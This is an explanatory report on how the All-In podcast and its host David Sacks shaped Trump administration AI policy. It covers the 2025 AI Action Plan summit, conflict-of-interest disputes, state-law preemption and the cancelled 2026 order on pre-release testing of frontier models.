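# The All-In Podcast's Influence on the Tech Right and US AI Policy

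## The show, its hosts and their route to the Trump administration

All-In is a weekly American podcast in which four technology investors, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, discuss business, technology and political news. It started in March 2020. Sacks later became President Donald Trump's first "AI czar", the informal title of the White House official who coordinates AI policy, and held that job until March 2026. Journalists now treat the show as a link between Silicon Valley and the administration. Basu (2026) wrote in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, a report for the news site Axios, that the podcast's network of investors "now feeds ideas and talent directly into the White House".

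Accelerationism is the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and under few legal limits. Its advocates in American politics usually argue that rules that slow American laboratories would let Chinese ones catch up. They often dismiss people who warn of an AI catastrophe as "doomers". Accelerationism's political base became the tech right, the technology investors and executives who moved towards Trump and the Republican Party, mostly between 2022 and 2024.

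### The podcast and its audience

The four hosts were friends who played poker regularly. When the pandemic stopped their games, they began recording their conversations, according to All-In's own history. They call themselves "the besties", and each has a stage name: Calacanis is the Moderator, Palihapitiya the Dictator, Sacks the Rainman and Friedberg the Sultan.

All four hosts have money in the industry they discuss. Calacanis, who is also the show's executive producer, invested early in Uber and the share-trading app Robinhood. Palihapitiya, a former senior executive at Facebook, runs the investment company Social Capital and the AI company 8090, and invested early in the workplace-software firms Slack and Yammer. Sacks was PayPal's first chief operating officer. He then founded Yammer, which Microsoft bought in 2012, and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He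 was an early investor in Uber, SpaceX and Slack, and he needed ethics waivers for his holdings when he entered government. Friedberg, a former Google executive, sold a company to the agriculture group Monsanto for $1.1 billion. He heads Ohalo, a plant-genetics business, and The Production Board, which builds and funds companies in food, farming and the life sciences.

A typical episode opens with jokes, often about the hosts' wealth, and then covers half a dozen topics with charts on screen. AI policy is only one of them. All-In's summary of the episode of 21 August 2026 lists Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, and "regulatory capture", in which regulated firms shape the rules, often to keep competitors out. It also lists midterm polling and the housing crisis. The next episode covered Nvidia's earnings, state bankruptcies, the war in Ukraine and a cancer vaccine. Not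 all guests come from the right. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat who worked for Presidents Clinton and Obama, gave the show a long interview that month.

The best public audience figure comes from the market research firm Podscribe. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, cited Podscribe's figure of about 750,000 combined downloads and YouTube views per episode, which placed the show among the top 100 podcasts in the United States. This figure measures plays rather than individual listeners. By 2026, the show's YouTube channel had more than a million subscribers.

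The annual All-In Summit reaches a much smaller and more carefully selected audience than the podcast. About 700 people attended the first, in Miami Beach in May 2022. For the 2024 summit, at the University of California, Los Angeles, All-In sold one type of pass, for $7,500, and reviewed every application. The pass included dinners for guests with shared interests, a poker tournament and what the organisers called "three nights of networking and outrageous parties". Close to 2,000 people came. In 2025, All-In screened applicants again and also offered scholarship passes to people early in their careers who could not pay the full price.

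The hosts used the show for business before they used it for politics. A person familiar with its production told Julia Black of The Information that they used it to find deals, build their brand and win recognition from the institutions and wealthy people who invest in venture funds. Black judged in *The 'All-In' Hosts Make the Leap from Investors to Influencers* that this had worked far better than rival firms' media ventures. Podcasting also let the hosts respond to a critical press without relying on it to reach the public.

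### The turn to Trump

Two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol in January 2021, the hosts released an episode in which Sacks held Trump "clearly" responsible and said that he had "disqualified himself from being a candidate at a national level". The other three hosts also criticized Trump harshly, according to Mediaite's *Unearthed Video Shows All In Podcast Hosts Savaging Trump*, which covered the clip when it resurfaced in 2024. On Twitter, Sacks called for the rioters to be prosecuted and wrote that the week had proved the critics of both Trump and "Big Tech" right. He later deleted these posts, and KION, a Californian broadcaster, quoted them after he had done so. CNN's investigative team counted at least 20 deleted posts, most of them critical of Trump, according to AlterNet's *This tech entrepreneur blamed Trump for Jan. 6 'insurrection'*.

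Sacks had never been a reliable partisan. He gave $50,000 to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign in 2012 and nearly $70,000 to Hillary Clinton's in 2016. He explains his later politics more by changes in Silicon Valley than by Trump himself. In an interview with the investor and podcaster Erik Torenberg, printed in *David Sacks' Intellectual Journey*, he said that the Valley had always been more than 90% Democratic but that "the real change came with Trump's 2016 election", and he described a political monoculture hardening from that point. That may explain why he broke with the Democrats, but not why he returned to Trump, whom he had called disqualified. He also backed other candidates first. In 2022 he gave more than $1 million to Senate candidates and sponsored a fundraiser for Republican hopefuls, among them JD Vance, later Trump's vice president. In May 2023 he moderated the online launch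 of Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination and donated $50,000 to it. A month later he held a fundraiser for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was then challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination.

Kennedy and Trump are both on All-In's list of notable guests, and Sacks raised money for both. On 6 June 2024 Sacks and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in the Pacific Heights district of San Francisco, with tickets from $50,000 to $300,000. About 80 people attended, and a campaign official said it raised $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Sacks also formally endorsed Trump, Fox News reported. Fortune (2024) described the fundraiser as a vivid sign of Silicon Valley's political split. Two weeks later Trump was a guest on the podcast, where he began by praising the house ("That made the biggest impression") and went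 on to discuss taxes and foreign policy.

On 15 July Sacks spoke on the first day of the Republican National Convention. Ten days later he was trading insults on X with two other well-known figures in the start-up world, Paul Graham and Parker Conrad, over the Democrats' replacement of Biden with Kamala Harris. Fortune (2024) described the quarrel as a long-running feud that had become public. The quarrel also involved an older grievance, since Sacks had replaced Conrad as chief executive of the software company Zenefits in 2016.

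The Los Angeles Times described the Trump supporters as a small but powerful group of defectors in a region whose technology entrepreneurs overwhelmingly backed Democrats. Venture capitalists organised for Harris too. By early August a group called VCs for Kamala had raised about $176,000, which Fortune (2024) compared with the $12 million raised at Sacks's house. The comparison is a little unfair, because Harris had been a candidate for less than three weeks and Trump's guests had paid at least $50,000 a head. Not all of the podcast's hosts turned to Trump. Calacanis and Friedberg did not host the June fundraiser, and in 2026 Basu described Calacanis as the political outlier, a frequent critic of Trump on Iran and inflation who otherwise shared his co-hosts' view of AI as a revolutionary technology.

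Trump named Sacks his AI and cryptocurrency czar on 5 December 2024. Sacks served as a special government employee, a part-time or temporary federal official who may keep outside work but must obey conflict-of-interest law. This status limited him to 130 days of government work a year, but it let him take the job without a Senate confirmation hearing and keep co-hosting the podcast.

Sacks could have taken most of his steps toward the administration without the podcast. He got to know the Republican Party as a donor and won Trump's attention with a private event at his home. The show's contribution is harder to measure, but it had made Sacks, an investor, into a public figure with a following among founders, and it gave Trump a long, friendly interview in front of that audience.

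### Andreessen, Horowitz and the other route

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who do not host All-In, reached Trump independently of the show. They run Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms. In July 2024, a month after the San Francisco fundraiser, they announced on their own podcast that they would back Trump. They said they would support any candidate who supported their "little tech" agenda, a programme for start-ups rather than giant technology companies.

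Andreessen had by then published the best-known statements of the accelerationist case. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) argued that campaigns to regulate AI combine sincere believers in the danger with businesses that expect rules to shut out their competitors, and that the businesses usually win. It called China's pursuit of AI dominance the greatest risk. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) went further, arguing that slowing AI will cause deaths the technology could have prevented. Critics doubt that principle drove the endorsement. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) contended that the administration had since turned against the industry and that the two men had wanted access and power all along. Disappointing policy is weak evidence of what they wanted two years earlier, though it does show that endorsing Trump did not give them control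 over it.

Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, also joined the government as director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service. Sriram Krishnan, another former member of the firm, became senior White House adviser on AI policy. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) reported that Krishnan "carried the torch" for Sacks inside the White House after Sacks left.

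Krishnan's job is one link between the two groups. Another is Andreessen Horowitz's own podcast, on which Sacks joined Andreessen, Horowitz and Torenberg in 2025. *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conversation as a case for "permissionless innovation", in which people may build without first asking a regulator, and for enabling builders instead of slowing them down. The two groups differ little on AI policy, but more in how they are organised. Andreessen Horowitz is a single firm with a declared political agenda and its own publications, while All-In belongs to four men with separate businesses, one of whom often attacks the president. Kupor's career has no evident connection with All-In, and it would be a mistake to credit the show with everything the tech right has obtained from Trump.

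By the autumn of 2026, both circles had members on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outsiders that advises the president but cannot make rules. Sacks remained its co-chair after he gave up the czar's job, and Friedberg was also a member. Basu pointed out that this put half of All-In's regular cast on the panel, alongside Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

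| Person | Connection | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | All-In host | AI czar until March 2026; PCAST co-chair |
| David Friedberg | All-In host | PCAST member |
| Chamath Palihapitiya | All-In host | No government post; a possible czar in September 2026, before Trump chose Jay Clayton |
| Jason Calacanis | All-In host | No government post |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | PCAST member |
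| Sriram Krishnan | Formerly at Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House AI adviser; left between March and September 2026 |
| Scott Kupor | First employee of Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |

### Three meanings of influence

People who call All-In influential may mean that it is a useful venue, where officials and executives meet each other and a receptive audience. Cabinet secretaries and senators come on the show, and Sayre and Simonetti describe the hosts' delight at a trip to the White House to interview the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. "We went to all of the private rooms," Friedberg said. In July 2025 the hosts shared a Washington stage with Vice President Vance and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia (Fortune, 2025). Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at the September 2026 summit, and *Trump and Jensen Huang unite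 against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) treated the call as a joint stand by the two men. But politicians go wherever there are listeners. Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg have all appeared on podcasts hosted by the technology journalist Kara Swisher (Fortune, 2026). A venue changes policy only if something happens there that would not have happened elsewhere, or if it admits people who would otherwise have had no access.

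Basu mainly argues that All-In is a network that supplies the government with people and the president with private advice. The network extends beyond the four hosts. Brad Gerstner, an investor who often fills in on the show, helped devise Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children. Curi reported that Sacks was still talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation months after leaving the White House. Responding to Basu, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" and credited the president's openness to technology leaders with widening America's lead. Testing this kind of influence requires finding out who spoke to whom before a particular decision, and whether the president listened to the adviser because of the podcast or because of money, office and old friendships.

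The third possibility is that All-In works as a **broadcaster** and changes its listeners' minds. Each episode gets about 750,000 plays, which is a lot for a business programme but few compared with the more than 150 million Americans who voted in 2024. The audience may have more influence than its size suggests, since it includes founders and investors who fund campaigns and run companies. But these listeners may already have agreed with the hosts, and download figures are not enough to tell whether the show persuaded them. That would take evidence of what listeners believed before and after, or at least of arguments that started on the show and were then taken up by people who had not used them before.

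## The July 2025 Washington summit and the charge of selling access

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, and the hosts of All-In presented it to several hundred people in Washington. They and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, ran the event, "Winning the AI Race," as a live podcast. Sacks took part both as a host of the show and as the AI czar whose plan they were launching. Four months later, in a long investigation of his investments, the New York Times alleged that All-In had planned to ask sponsors of the summit for $1 million each.

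### The launch of the AI Action Plan

The four hosts and the forum's co-founders, Jacob Helberg, Christian Garrett and Delian Asparouhov, discussed the AI Action Plan and interviewed guests. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, called the event a "sometimes surreal display" of politics, policy and entertainment. The government guests included Vice President Vance and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The industry guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the rival chipmaker AMD, Gmail creator Paul Buchheit, and James Litinsky, head of the rare-earths company MP Materials. The organisers' announcement, which Whom You Know (2025) reposted, listed Helberg as the moderator of a conversation with Sacks and cabinet officials. Of the seven people running the discussion, Sacks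 already worked for the administration and Helberg was Trump's nominee for a senior post at the State Department.

None of the speakers Goldman quotes criticised the plan. Vance warned, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." Friedberg said that AI was "not destroying jobs" and accused the media of ignoring the jobs AI was creating. Su called the plan "an excellent blueprint". Trump gave the keynote. It was his first major speech on AI since returning to office, according to the NYSE's event page, *Winning the AI Race*. He also signed three executive orders there, one to speed up permits for data centres, one to promote exports of American AI systems, and one to stop federal agencies from buying models that the administration considered "woke".

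The plan made more than 90 recommendations in 28 pages, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It called for loosening federal and state rules that it described as holding AI back, and for building more data centres and the power supply to run them. It also called for making American technology easier to export to approved countries while limiting China's access to it. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, adds that any frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) the government buys would have to reflect "objective truth" and be free of "top-down ideological bias".

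Trump had commissioned the plan in January, after revoking President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Goldman reported that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had come from Andreessen Horowitz, produced it over the following six months. Sacks, Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed its introduction. The plan was finished before the podcast began filming. The other three hosts of All-In held no government post at the time, and neither Goldman nor Skadden credits them with any part in drafting it.

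The show's connection to the plan's text therefore depends on Sacks. He told the audience, on his own show's stage, that he had never expected to enter government until Trump came on All-In. If so, the podcast helped put one of the plan's main authors in his job, which matters more than a day of friendly publicity. But this is Sacks's own account, and Trump had already attended the fundraiser at his house two weeks before the interview.

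### The $1 million sponsorship offer

*Trump's SF AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself* (2025), a digest of the Times investigation by the San Francisco news site SFist, states the charge of selling access most bluntly. According to the article, Sacks wanted All-In to be the named host of Trump's July announcement, and the podcast planned to charge every sponsor $1 million to attend a private reception. The White House apparently thought this looked improper, and Visa and the New York Stock Exchange hosted instead.

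SFist is openly hostile to Sacks and was relaying another newspaper's reporting. It does not name any official who objected, and it misidentifies the hosts, who were All-In and Hill and Valley according to both Goldman, who covered the event, and the stock exchange's own page. Visa and the exchange were more probably sponsors. SFist does not say what either company paid, so the $1 million is an asking price, and there is no evidence that anyone paid it. SFist also does not say who would have been at the reception, so a sponsor might have been paying to meet the president, a few cabinet members or only the hosts. If White House staff did step in, they may have changed the terms of the event, but All-In still appeared on stage.

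Companies often sponsor conferences, partly to get near the speakers. This case was different because the main attractions were the president and his officials, and one of the show's four hosts was also an official. The price was more than 130 times the $7,500 that All-In had charged for a pass to its own summit the year before.

Sacks replied by posting on X a four-page letter that a defamation law firm had written to the Times for him. According to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*, the lawyers said that he had given up any podcast revenue tied to AI or crypto companies, and that the newspaper had falsely implied that All-In hosted the summit for financial gain. As TheWrap reports it, they denied the motive but left open whether the show asked sponsors for the money. Robert Wright's *The David Sacks Problem(s)*, in NonZero, points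 out another weakness in the letter. The lawyers wrote it five days before the Times article came out, so they were answering reporters' questions, some of which may never have become claims in print.

Sacks's promise about revenue is also narrower than it sounds. Neither Visa nor the New York Stock Exchange is chiefly an AI or crypto company, and the promise would not obviously cover the show's other income. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, highlighted the Times's finding that his government role had greatly raised All-In's profile and expanded its business, including sales of event tickets and an All-In tequila at $1,200 a bottle. The show put 7,500 bottles on sale in June 2025, worth $9 million at list price, and sold out within two days. Here the benefit ran from the White House to the podcast, while most discussion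 of All-In's influence assumes the opposite.

### What Sacks sold and what he kept

On 30 November 2025, the Times published an investigation by five reporters. They concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, which he denied (Fortune, 2025). They counted 708 technology investments he held directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures. Of these, 449 were in companies with ties to AI. He had also kept 20 crypto investments.

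By March 2025 Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). In June the White House posted a memo on his sales of stakes in large AI developers and cloud companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Axios (2025) credited him with taking steps to reduce the risk of conflicts. He also sold his Amazon holdings. On All-In, Sacks said that he had given up positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve".

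The figure of 449 is hard to interpret because it counts companies without measuring the value of each stake. According to SFist, many of them appear in Sacks's disclosures as hardware or software businesses but call themselves AI companies in their marketing. A small share in such a firm might gain almost nothing from federal AI policy. Craft had backed others with a more direct interest in government decisions, including Anduril, a defence company that sells to the government, and the AI coding start-up Replit. Sacks's filings don't show how much he stood to gain, since they gave no values for his remaining stakes and, the Times reported, omitted the dates on which he sold the others. These gaps make it hard to check either his claim that he lost money by serving or the claim that he profited.

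Sacks could keep these investments because the White House gave him ethics waivers. Federal law makes it a crime for an official to take part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that affects his own finances. The rule covers special government employees such as Sacks. It usually doesn't apply to broad policy that affects the whole economy, but it can apply to a measure aimed at a single industry. An official with such an interest may sell the asset, stay out of the matter, or seek a waiver. His superiors may grant the waiver if he has fully disclosed the interest and they judge it "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his work.

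In Sacks's case, the White House consulted the Office of Government Ethics but made the decision itself, according to a letter from Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren on the Senate Banking Committee's website. Warren objected that the public could not verify the facts behind the crypto waiver because the White House had not released Sacks's financial disclosure form. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". She said they lacked objective analysis and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks answered that the ethics office had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments.

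That last point is hard to accept as he put it. An official needs a waiver only if he has an interest that would otherwise bar him from the matter, and the waiver lets him act while he still has it. Wright argued in NonZero that Sacks had a conflict in the strict sense, and would have had one even if he had opposed the policies that helped his portfolio. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, defended Sacks, saying he had dealt with potential conflicts before starting work and calling him "an invaluable asset" to Trump's technology agenda. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and dozens of Sacks's other friends in the industry praised him on X. The Times stood by its reporting.

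### Chip exports

Sacks's work on chip exports involved far more money than the summit. The Times reported that he had given technology executives significant access to the White House and pushed for looser rules that could bring Nvidia and other chipmakers up to $200 billion in new sales abroad. His lawyers denied any improper relationship with Huang and said the newspaper had dropped a reference to a dinner between the two men that never took place.

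In May 2025 Sacks negotiated a deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks business interests in government. The group says he held an investment in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. It also stresses that a few weeks before the deal, the man who controls the Emirati sovereign wealth fund had put $2 billion into World Liberty Financial, a Trump family crypto business. According to SFist, White House officials opposed the deal on national security grounds.

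The order of events is suspicious, but it does not show that the money bought the chips. If the money did buy them, it went to the president's business and had nothing to do with a podcast. George Packer, a writer for The Atlantic, estimates in Spokane Public Radio's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026) that Trump's crypto wealth has grown by at least $7.5 billion since 2024. A foreign government that wanted Trump's favour had more direct ways to seek it than sponsoring All-In.

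The Revolving Door Project also calls Sacks instrumental in allowing Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips to China, which reversed the approach of both Biden and Trump's first term. Allowing these sales is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's aim of limiting China's access to American technology. The chipmakers had also earned less from the change than they hoped, because as of July 2026 China was still blocking its companies from buying the chips.

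### Money, decisions and the law

On the published evidence, All-In probably did try to sell access, in the sense that it planned to charge sponsors $1 million for a reception attached to a presidential event. The Times reported this after months of work, and in their reply Sacks's lawyers disputed the purpose of the offer more clearly than the offer itself. It is not known whether any sponsor paid that price or, if one did, whom it met. The White House sees nothing wrong with access as such. In his reply to Basu, Desai contrasted Trump's openness to technology leaders with the Biden administration's habit of "castigating them". That is a reasonable defence of listening to executives, but it does not explain why a podcast should charge them to be heard.

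The case that anyone bought a decision is much weaker. Sacks and Krishnan had finished the Action Plan before the summit opened, and the Emirati deal was two months old. Huang and Su had a great deal to gain from looser export rules, but none of the coverage reports that Nvidia or AMD paid All-In. Visa and the New York Stock Exchange do not make AI chips or models, although Sacks's other field, crypto, could affect both businesses. His policies helped his friends and many of his own investments, and Wright thought this so obvious that Sacks had little reason to dispute it. But Sacks had argued for light regulation alongside investors who shared his views and needed no payment to hold them. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that Sacks's judgment was a "bigger problem" than his conflicts of interest.

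As Wright noted, the Times did not accuse Sacks of breaking the law. Selling a place at a reception is also a poor fit for the federal bribery statute, which requires a payment in exchange for an official act. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not, on its own, an official act. The waivers protect Sacks against the conflict-of-interest statute as long as he disclosed his interests fully. Clark objects that the White House used them to permit conduct the statute would ordinarily forbid, which makes the absence of a crime less reassuring. Public Citizen drew a similar conclusion and asked Congress to reform or abolish the category of special government employee.

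The least settled legal question is how many days Sacks worked for the government. Unlike ordinary officials, special government employees may accept private pay for time they spend on government work, because the 130-day limit is meant to keep their service temporary. Any day with more than trivial work counts towards the limit. In September 2025, eight members of Congress asked Sacks for a list of his days in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025). They calculated that if he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July, two days after the summit. Craft and the White House gave no total. Craft said that Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said that it counted only the days on which he worked as czar.

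## The fights over state AI laws and pre-release testing

David Sacks was directly involved in two of the Trump administration's main decisions on AI regulation. In 2025, as AI czar, he worked to override state AI laws. In May 2026, two months after leaving that job, he phoned Trump on the morning the president was due to sign an order on testing new AI models, and Trump called off the signing.

### State AI laws

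Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. Congress has passed no general AI law, so the states have written their own. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Many AI companies and investors object to having to comply with all these laws at once. Sacks linked this objection to competition with China in a January 2026 conversation with Marc Benioff. With "1,200 different AI laws in the states", he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race" (Fortune, 2026). His figure is closer to the number of AI bills introduced in state legislatures in a year, most of which never pass. States adopted about 100 AI measures in their 2025 sessions, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

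Supporters of preemption came closest to winning in Congress in the spring of 2025. In May the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Sacks supported it. In the Senate its chief backer, Ted Cruz, tied it to federal broadband money and then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and musicians' likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. But many Republicans did object, including 17 Republican governors who had asked Congress to drop it.

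The idea of preempting state AI laws came back within weeks. Trump called for a single federal standard at the July summit in Washington, and the AI Action Plan proposed withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. In November House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed. The same month someone leaked a draft executive order on state laws. In the Verge article *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, Nguyen described the order as a power play by Sacks to become "America's AI policy gatekeeper".

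Trump signed a version of that order on 11 December. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and ordered a review of laws that required ideological bias or altered truthful model outputs. It also restricted some federal broadband money for states that did not comply, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary in a database of AI legislation. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the special adviser for AI and crypto, a post Sacks held, to work with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on drafting a bill that would override conflicting state laws.

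A president cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised news outlets for reporting that Trump had done so on his own. Trump's order let the administration sue states, withhold money from them and ask Congress for a law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but New York and California went on passing laws on frontier models.

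The order also turned part of Trump's coalition against Sacks. Nguyen's *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* covered the reaction among Trump's populist supporters, many of whom distrust Silicon Valley and did not want Washington to take away states' power to regulate AI for the industry's benefit. By May 2026 the White House was making exceptions. It had told OpenAI it could seek state-level regulation, people with knowledge of the matter told Semafor.

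Congress has since scaled back the idea. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It had not become law by early December, and Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, the publication Transformer reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the Democrats' midterm gains to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thought those gains might produce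 a federal standard.

Sacks probably shaped the December order more than any other adviser, and he secured a formal role in carrying it out. But Trump, Cruz, the House leadership and much of the industry also wanted preemption, so the administration might well have tried something similar without him. A year later, most of the state laws he wanted to override remained in place.

### Mythos and the draft order on testing

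In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find weaknesses in software. Earlier models could find flaws but struggled to tell whether attackers could exploit them. Mythos could chain several unknown flaws into a sophisticated attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected companies so they could fix their systems first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

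The government already had a voluntary scheme in which officials test frontier models for dangerous abilities before their public release. Several companies shared their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) noted that the centre's experts may not have access to classified information or the most advanced cyber-security skills. Officials also disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

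The draft order was much milder than Hassett's idea. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government would help to select. Those partners would get early access so that they could strengthen critical infrastructure. Most of the remaining text concerned the government's own computer systems.

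### The case against review and the case for it

Sacks accepted that Mythos was a real danger and that the country needed defences against it. But on All-In in May he said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and its rivals were already keeping such models from the public. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) quotes him as saying that "AI ideologues or doomers" wanted to use Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that he privately told Trump that review would slow American companies and help China. He also feared that a voluntary system would eventually become mandatory.

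That fear has some basis. The draft ruled out mandatory licensing, but a later president could revoke that clause with a signature and would inherit a working system of tests, thresholds and early access. Companies may also find it hard to refuse a government that buys their products or, in Anthropic's case, is fighting them in court. The scheme may already have been less voluntary than the draft implied. According to The Daily Beast, a senior White House official told Politico that it was not mandatory "but we did get an agreement from all of them".

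Delay was another drawback. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the order but conceded that companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who had noted that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. At that pace, a 90-day review could have held up several models at once, and it was unclear whether the government had enough staff to examine them all.

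Frazier and Rozenshtein replied that stopping the order would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. This had already happened with Mythos, which the White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from sharing with more companies. They also argued that if a released model caused a serious attack, politicians would rush to write harsher rules. Their reply answers Sacks's claim that no problem existed, because a company's decision to hold back one model does not bind its competitors or settle what the government may ask for. It is weaker on delay, where the case for the order depends on how much officials could find in 90 days that they could not find in 30.

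OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured voluntary vetting. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Sacks's warning about burdens on industry therefore did not reflect the views of two of the companies the order would have affected most, although other industry officials had asked for the review to last 14 days instead of 90.

Populist Republicans wanted much more than the draft offered. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters wrote to the president, urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. On 22 May the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reported that 79% wanted the government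 to test models for safety before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for regulation, and people readily agree to safety tests when they aren't asked what delay they would accept. Still, majorities that large make it hard to argue that Trump's voters demanded the light regulation Sacks was defending.

### The calls before the signing

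White House officials thought Sacks had accepted the order. Kratsios and two other officials had briefed him, and he had signalled that he could live with it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which relayed Washington Post reporting. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited technology executives to a ceremony the next afternoon. That night Sacks began to object. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", a senior White House official told Cai and her colleagues. Trump cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

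Trump may not have needed much persuading. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributed the second remark to Sacks, but Axios did not name the speaker. Trump's dislike of regulation helps explain why he listened to Sacks, but not why his staff got as far as inviting guests or why he changed his mind that morning.

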